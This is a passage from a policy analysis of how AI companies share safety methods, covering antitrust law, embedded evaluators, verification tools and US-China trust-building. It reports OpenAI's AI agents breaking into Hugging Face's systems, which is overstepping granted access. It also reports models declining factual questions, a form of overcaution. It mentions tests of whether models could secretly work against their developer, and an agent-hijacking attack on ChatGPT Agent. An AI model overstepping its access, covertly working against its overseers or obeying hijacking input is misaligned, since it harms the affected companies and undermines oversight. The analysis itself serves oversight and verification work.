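Anthropic has a different theory of how its work helps competitors, which Amodei calls the race to the top. It has three steps:

1. Anthropic publishes its safety methods and its analyses of risk, and adopts careful practices.
2. Competitors copy them, because the methods are free and because recruits, customers and journalists favor careful companies.
3. The whole industry becomes less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

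For the second step, Amodei relies mainly on his experience of hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and in a reply to the essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that candidates might name a practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

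The third step does not follow from the first two. Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose the industry has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without Anthropic. If copying Anthropic's methods lowers that by three percentage points and the faster race adds two, the risk falls to 9%, but if the faster race adds four, it rises to 11%. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

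Mowshowitz thinks the trade is bad because Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to race too, and even the best safety practices it is encouraging are "woefully inadequate". Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to try to be first.

B can use the papers without settling this argument about Anthropic's motives. But the race to the top is a weaker reason to expect another paper, because a company that competes on safety gives up some of its advantage with each method it publishes.

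### What the companies have shared

The main channel for private sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The arrangement is voluntary, and Felstead notes that very little is public about how it works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the members exchange useful warnings.

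Forum members' response to distillation suggests that their sharing has limits. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as blaming competition law. The companies have a strong shared interest in catching those who copy their models, and each holds only some of the clues, such as account details and patterns of use. If they struggled to share even these, B shouldn't expect the Forum to arrange delivery of A's best classifier.

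Some members may have gone further on their own. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to counter copying by Chinese companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models helped too readily with harmful requests. Felstead argues that cross-testing can reveal problems that a company misses in its own models.

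Cross-testing avoids many of the problems with handing over a technique. A doesn't have to give B its test, and B doesn't have to trust A's result, because B can ask its own model the same questions. A has a commercial reason to make B look bad, but B can publicly dispute an unfair result. However, the 2025 exercise was only a pilot, and it used released models, so neither company had to reveal what it was building next.

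Other safety tools, such as Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's free classifiers, require no promise at all, because any rival can download them.

As these examples show, companies publish ideas, test results and general-purpose filters, and usually keep their specialized training data, strongest filters and security details private. B can therefore get a method from Anthropic and a general tool from OpenAI, but would still have to make its own bioweapons filter.

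In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

In November 2026, OpenAI also published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time, information that companies usually keep secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". The company described the record as competitively sensitive and said it hoped to help establish a shared measure of progress. Publishing it may have hurt OpenAI, since rivals can now see how fast it is improving. But a company that is ahead also gains from showing its lead, so the record is only modest evidence that OpenAI would share something more useful.

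### Kept and withdrawn promises

If B can't tell what A intends, it can look at whether A kept its earlier promises. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. One of the commitments was to share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. They searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for every question where they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, and the average was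 53%.

The scores measure only what companies disclosed. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could lose points for work it had done but not disclosed. This probably explains some of the low scores for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Apple also had less than six months between signing and the cutoff. But a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

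The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may have encouraged them to keep their commitments, but they were also among the earliest to sign. Two of the 30 questions were about a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information, so joining one might by itself have raised a company's score by up to seven percentage points.

B therefore shouldn't read OpenAI's score as an 83% chance that OpenAI would deliver a classifier. The study is more useful as a guide to what B should ask for. Wang and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague to judge, and they recommend that companies state exactly what they will do and what evidence will show they have done it. "We will send these files by June 1" would meet that standard, unlike "we will share our approach."

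A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

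The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But that was also true when Anthropic made the pledge. Since then, the company had become much larger and its models more capable, so it might have more to lose by pausing, which made the pledge time-inconsistent.

Later in 2026, Anthropic made a more limited statement, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. This is easier to believe than the old pledge because Anthropic would lose much less ground if its rivals had stopped too, but it is less useful because any one of those rivals can prevent the pause by continuing development. In November, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he named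 no test result that would lead it to that conclusion.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost". It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause should probably lower B's trust in A's offer of a classifier only slightly. A company that pauses might lose its lead, whereas sharing a classifier would put it at much less of a disadvantage. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A would deliver the classifier. If 70% of companies that would deliver one would also have dropped such a pledge, compared with 90% of companies that wouldn't deliver, B's estimate should fall to 25%. B should be much warier of a promise that could make A lose its lead, such as one to share every future safety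 technique.

### What competition law allows

American companies often say that antitrust (competition) law keeps them from working together on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects (per se violations). They judge most others under the rule of reason, comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. Just Security warns that arguments about public safety fare poorly even under that test.

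Sharing technical warnings is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, said it should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical facts, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It did not cover prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. It also does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

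An agreement to slow down is much riskier than one to share safety techniques. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The difference matters to B because companies may use "safety cooperation" to mean either. The table roughly shows how the risk might vary for A and B.

| What A and B do | Main concern | Legal risk |
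|---|---|---|
| A publishes its method | Little, since A and B agree on nothing | Low |
| A warns B about a jailbreak | The warning might reveal business plans | Low |
| A gives B the classifier | A might attach conditions that limit how B competes | Low to moderate |
| They test each other's unreleased models | Each learns what the other will soon sell | Moderate |
| They set a safety standard for releases | The standard might keep out smaller companies | Moderate |
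| They agree to delay their next models | Customers wait longer for better products | High |

OpenAI's Charter promise could fall into the riskiest group. OpenAI is free to drop a product on its own, but if it signed an agreement with a rival to "stop competing", a court might ask whether the two companies had divided up the market.

Even helpful sharing can harm a company that is left out. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may be released. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let a group of organizations use an early version of its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members got a model that nobody else could use, and one legal analysis argued that the arrangement might violate the Sherman Act. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar problem, since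 none of its members is a startup.

### Is the law an excuse?

Companies have some reason to worry that cooperating could bring antitrust action. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Lawfare argues that risk-averse companies may avoid cooperating if they merely think the authorities might act.

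Private lawsuits are also a danger. In September 2026, a lawsuit in California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, the main evidence was an essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace, and same-day public replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis. The lawsuit claims that a slowdown would give paying subscribers less for their money. The companies have to pay for a legal defense even though publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from making a secret deal.

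Even a small legal risk can stop a sincere company from sharing. In the original example, sharing the classifier left A $2 million ahead. If its lawyers see a 3% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $3 million, and A does better by keeping the classifier to itself.

However, officials have been skeptical that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects them of trying to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety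 and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

The companies also disagree with one another about whether they need a waiver to discuss safety. Amodei wants the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver. They may disagree partly because they have different conversations in mind. Amodei was calling for rivals to coordinate a slower pace, while the talks Lehane described seem to have been about safety work in general, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

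If A says the law prevents it from cooperating, B can judge that excuse by what A does instead. The excuse is believable if A's lawyers won't let it promise to delay a model. If they won't let it send B a classifier, A could still publish the method or ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they would challenge a planned arrangement. A review often takes months, so it is little use for an urgent warning, but A could easily have sought one before offering a classifier. If A keeps talking about sharing but does neither, the law is probably not its main reason for holding back.

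### Proposed remedies

The quickest remedy would be a new statement from the Justice Department and the FTC, like the one on cybersecurity. It would reassure companies about enforcement by those two agencies but would not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress dealt with this problem for cybersecurity in 2015 by exempting the sharing of certain information from antitrust law.

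The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, which Holland & Knight considers only partial. According to Just Security, companies generally can't use the law's notification process for the quick, informal exchanges that safety researchers often need.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill modeled on the cybersecurity law. It would let companies share information and help one another with six kinds of serious risk, including AI that assists with biological weapons, AI that people can't easily oversee or shut down, and distillation by China and three other countries. Companies could also agree to delay a model because of one of these risks if they told the Justice Department first. Just Security's account is favorable, but its authors had developed an earlier proposal and their organization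 advised the bill's sponsors.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Bloomberg reported that the Schiff-Banks text had already been added to the bill.

To answer Ferguson's suspicion, the bill would make companies prove that they acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they received, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop them. The bill would probably cover A's gift of a bioweapons classifier. It might not cover a training method that made B's models both safer and more useful, because A would struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. A's lawyers might have the same worry if A sold the classifier to B.

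Some kinds of sharing don't need a new law. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that AI companies publish information about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. A company that publishes its findings doesn't need an agreement with its rivals, and companies outside the Forum can read them too.

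## Verifying delivery and use

Anyone can see whether a company has published a paper. But if A sends its classifier to B privately, the two companies may later disagree about what A sent, how well it worked and what B did with it. Each has reasons to lie, so each will want evidence that doesn't depend on the other's word.

### Four things to check

| Question | Who wants to know | Evidence | What the check exposes |
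|---|---|---|---|
| Did A deliver everything? | B | A list of promised files, and a comparison with what A uses itself | Some of A's internal systems |
| Does it work? | Both | Error rates on prompts that A has never seen | The classifier's weak points |
| Does B use it? | A | B's settings and its records of blocked requests | B's products and its customers' conversations |
| Has B diverted it to other ends? | A | Records of B's training data and of who opened the files | Almost everything B is working on |

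B can count the files it receives, but only someone inside A can tell whether A has kept a better version. A's own gain depends on B using the classifier, so A needs to know whether B does.

Diversion is the hardest to check. A would have to see all of B's training to be confident that B had not trained a weapons model on A's examples, and B would never allow that. A can avoid most of the problem by sending the classifier without the examples.

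### Tests by the receiver and by a neutral body

B can do much of the checking itself. Besides counting the classifier's errors on its own prompts, B can build a second classifier from A's written rules and compare the two. If B's version catches many requests that A's version misses, A may have left something out. Companies routinely test software this way, and B reveals nothing to A by doing it.

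But B can't run these tests until it has the classifier. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem in 1962: buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. If A wants something in return for the classifier, neither side will want to hand over its part first.

A neutral laboratory can test the classifier before B receives it. A gives the laboratory the files, B supplies some of the prompts, and the laboratory tells both companies only the error rates. Government institutes already do similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The institutes' joint work with OpenAI has included attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

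In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. A laboratory that had stopped earlier would have given the product a much better report, so B should ask how hard the laboratory looked for flaws as well as what it found.

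OpenAI volunteered its own products for these tests, which were not meant to settle a dispute between rivals. Such a dispute would put more pressure on the tester. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to consider CAISI neutral, since it is part of NIST, the agency that put Dual_EC_DRBG into a standard.

Testing the classifier can't show whether B uses it. Even testing B's finished products leaves gaps, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks can arise when a company uses a model internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. If B filtered its public chatbot but gave its staff an unfiltered one, an outside tester would not find out.

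### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having such evaluators and proposed that other leading companies do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

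Until then, outside reviewers had mostly worked from what a company chose to show them. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, relied partly on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six evaluators have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

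OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. The table shows the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
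| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Four months, and mostly pre-approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest round of trial-and-error training | One training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

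OpenAI's assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they can see much less than an employee can. None of them can read the company's internal messages, according to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

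Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can have confidential information removed from them, but it can't have a finding removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property.

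The terms had been stricter during a pilot at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied them with devices that never left the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

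The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture for this reason, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

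An evaluator who worked at both A and B could compare the classifier A uses with the one B received, then check whether B had switched it on. But the companies would fear an evaluator with that much access the most. They could instead use two teams from the same organization and let the teams exchange only agreed facts, such as whether the two classifiers were identical.

The evaluators' existing assignments would also need to change. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what A would want to know about B. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a suitable method, in which a developer states its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. B could claim, for example, that it runs the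 classifier on every public conversation and blocks any text that scores above 0.5.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, and it imposes no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to have four layers of oversight:

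1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

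An outside auditor could easily find out whether B's bioweapons filter was running, but it would report to B's board, not to A. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test anything. B could therefore choose an undemanding auditor. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to decide what an auditor should tell a company that has shared a technique.

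The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Until Congress passes such a law, a company can narrow or end its evaluators' access.

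### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Some methods can prove a fact about a file or a calculation without revealing anything else. The simplest is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can practically make a different file with the same code. If the laboratory gives B the fingerprint of the classifier it tested, B can confirm within seconds that A has delivered the same one. Software companies use fingerprints every day. A matching fingerprint shows that A hasn't swapped the file, but not that the file is any good.

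A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In principle, B could use one to prove that A's classifier had approved a particular answer while keeping the conversation secret. But making such a proof can take far more computing than the calculation itself, so B could hardly make one for every message on a busy chatbot.

Recomputation takes fewer resources. A checker records the data entering and leaving B's servers, picks some of it at random, repeats that part of the work on a trusted machine and compares the results. To check that B is using A's classifier, the checker would run a sample of B's conversations through its own copy and see whether B had blocked the same ones. The checker would have to read the sampled conversations, unless B let the trusted machine do the comparison and report only the result.

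If B skipped the classifier for one conversation in 100, a checker that examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But if B exempted a single customer who accounted for one conversation in 10,000, the same check would miss the exemption about 97% of the time. Recomputation also fails if B can route some conversations around the recording equipment.

These tools are still prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo wants companies to be able to prove narrow claims, such as that a server is running a specific model that passed certain tests, without revealing the model's weights or customer data. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies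 build verification tools, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

Other plans are at an earlier stage. IFP proposes a consortium led by CAISI and industry, with prize competitions, shared test hardware and a data center built so that outsiders can verify everything in it.

### A staged exchange for A's classifier

A and B could combine these tools so that neither has to trust the other very much at once. They would first write down which files A will send, how well the classifier should perform, and where B will use it.

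A then sends B a sample of its 20,000 training examples. A would choose good ones if it could, so B picks the sample. A first sends B a fingerprint of every example. B then picks 200 at random, A reveals them, and B checks that they match their fingerprints. If 5% of the set is junk, B will almost certainly find some. The laboratory can examine any examples too dangerous to send. A can still cheat by leaving a whole subject out of the set, because B samples only from what A included. If B takes the 200 examples and abandons the deal, A has given away only 1% of the set.

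Next, the laboratory tests the classifier on 500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. If A promised that the classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts, a score between 93% and 97% is consistent with that promise. The laboratory gives B the fingerprint of what it tested. A could still have hidden a backdoor, which ordinary testing may not find. The laboratory reports only totals, because B could otherwise look for weaknesses by submitting carefully chosen prompts and seeing which got through.

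The laboratory is a risk at this stage because it holds the classifier and can leak it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a laboratory holding every company's safety tools would attract more skilled attackers.

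After a good result, A delivers everything and B checks the fingerprint. If A has put down a $5 million deposit, the bank can return it when the laboratory reports a passing score and the fingerprints match, so B can't block the refund out of spite. A can still hold back advice that no contract listed, such as which faults to look for in the surrounding software. After delivery, B can use the classifier however it likes.

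The last stage is checking how B uses the classifier. A can send harmful prompts to B's public chatbot, much as OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models in 2025. An embedded evaluator can make surprise checks of B's settings and examine its logs. B can still cheat by recognizing the test accounts, loosening the filter between visits or keeping an unfiltered model that the evaluator never sees. A can cheat too, by using the checks to learn about B's unreleased products or by falsely accusing B of breaking the agreement.

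By this point A has little to withhold except updates. Suppose B would earn an extra $300,000 each quarter by loosening the filter, and the next version is worth $400,000 to it. If A withholds that version whenever it catches B cheating, B should stay honest only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 75%. But withholding the update also hurts A, because it leaves B's models less safe, so B may suspect that A would send it anyway.

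### Can anyone verify what China does?

If B is Chinese, Washington may doubt that any of these checks would work. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honored any AI commitments, whereas the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments could be verified. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A social media account linked to Chinese state media expressed a similar doubt about the United States, saying that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

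Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that human inspectors could verify even a slowdown in AI development. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment, and read internal messages, code and records of computer activity. AI systems would help them search for suspicious activity. The two governments would look for hidden projects by counting chips from manufacturers' production and sales records, comparing the total with what each company had declared, and checking satellite images and electricity use.

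A state might defeat today's verification tools by faking a computer's workload or extracting secret keys from its hardware. Choussat and Khoja don't claim the tools are ready, but they think people on site can manage without them, just as American and Russian inspectors once counted nuclear warheads by hand.

But an inspector at an AI company would have much more to look at than a warhead inspector does. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate. They had six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last one, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as "often missing key details,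 wrong, overconfident". Inspectors who stayed for years would do better, but a government might try to fool them.

Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors from a rival state read company messages and code. Companies have resisted giving even evaluators from their own country much less access than that. OpenAI won't let its chosen assessors read internal messages, and Anthropic hides its model architecture from METR. Choussat and Khoja argue that China could steal most American AI secrets anyway. Even if that is true, theft takes time and sometimes fails, so American companies would still lose something by letting inspectors in.

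Amodo and IFP want governments to develop verification tools now in case they ever need an agreement. Such tools would expose less than inspectors would, but nobody has shown that they can withstand a determined state. Governments could use both. Amodo would back up its tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Choussat and Khoja expect a slowdown to give governments time to develop better technology.

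### Shared methods and limits on development

Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, but his claim about all AI commitments is too broad. If a Chinese company promised to publish a bioweapons filter, anyone could verify the promise by downloading the filter. If an American company sent a filter to China, the Chinese receiver would want to check the delivery and could do so without an American inspector.

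Inspectors verifying a limit on development have to search the whole country, because one secret data center could violate it. If B instead promises to use a classifier, A can start by testing the products B has already declared. Even if B also has a secret unfiltered model, the classifier still stops a poisoner who uses the public one.

Mistakes usually do less harm too. Washington could lose its lead if it wrongly believed that China had stopped developing more powerful AI. If A wrongly believes that B is using the classifier, A loses the $2 million that sharing cost it in competition and gets no extra safety.

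Diversion is the exception, and it may be even harder to detect than a broken limit. Training one of the most powerful models takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which leave traces in sales records and satellite images. Copying a set of training examples takes a few minutes and leaves no such traces, so before sending the package, A has to judge what B could do with it.

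## Building trust in small steps: the United States and China

When a giver cannot check what the receiver does, it has to rely on what it expects the receiver to do. Trust-building tries to change that expectation, while verification establishes whether someone did a particular thing. If an inspector confirms that B had the classifier switched on last Tuesday, A learns only that it was on that day. A trusts B if it expects B to keep the classifier on after the inspector leaves.

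Thorough checking can even get in the way of trust because, like the $5 million contract, it makes honest and dishonest companies behave the same way.

Rival governments often start with confidence-building measures, which are limited steps meant to reduce mistrust, such as a hotline or an exchange of visits. These can fail just when the two sides need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

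### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce tension without first agreeing on anything. One side announces a small friendly act and a date for it, explains that it is part of a plan to reduce tension, and carries it out on that date whatever the rival has said. It invites the rival to do something similar. If the rival does, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists that move and later tries another small step. The first side keeps its main defenses throughout, so no single step can ruin it.

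The usual example is President John F. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too. Within two months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the year before, so they might have reached the treaty anyway. The United States had also just finished a long series of atmospheric tests, so it gave up little by pausing.

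### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model in 2000 that explains why it matters how much a government stands to lose by cooperating. In the model, two governments deal with each other twice, first over something small and then over something large. Each is either trustworthy, meaning that it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, or untrustworthy, meaning the reverse. Neither knows which kind the other is. An untrustworthy government may cooperate the first time so that it can exploit its rival the second time.

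The first step is reassuring only if an untrustworthy government would lose too much by taking it. It also has to be small enough for a trustworthy government to survive a betrayal. For example, when Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda. In December 1988, he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have given up those forces, and Western leaders took the announcement much more seriously.

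A simplified calculation shows how narrow the range of useful steps can be. Suppose a trustworthy government would gain 10 if its rival responded well to a first step, but would take a loss if the rival gave nothing back. If it sees a 30% chance of a good response, the step is worth taking as long as the loss would be no more than about 4.3. If an untrustworthy government could gain 3 by pretending to be trustworthy, the step has to involve a loss of more than 3 to deter it, so any loss between 3 and 4.3 would work.

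If the chance of a good response is only 20%, the trustworthy government can justify risking no more than 2.5. An untrustworthy government would also be willing to take a step that small, just to appear trustworthy. The trustworthy government therefore needs a step that would harm an untrustworthy government more than a trustworthy one.

Osgood and Kydd would therefore give somewhat different advice. Osgood hoped that a series of small steps would gradually reduce suspicion. In Kydd's model, a rival learns nothing from a step that any government would take, and repeating the step doesn't help.

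### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

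In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stalled talks in Geneva partly to who attended. They recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts. Diplomats can promise to exchange tests, but they need experts with them to judge whether the tests are any good.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman was less specific, saying that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

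This was typical of the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". That may let politicians on both sides claim success, but an ambiguous promise is a poor first step in either model, because a government can't earn much trust by keeping a promise if nobody knows exactly what it promised.

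### The September agreement

The next agreement was clearer. In late September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published nearly the same text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference between the texts was that the White House called the subject super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it AI.

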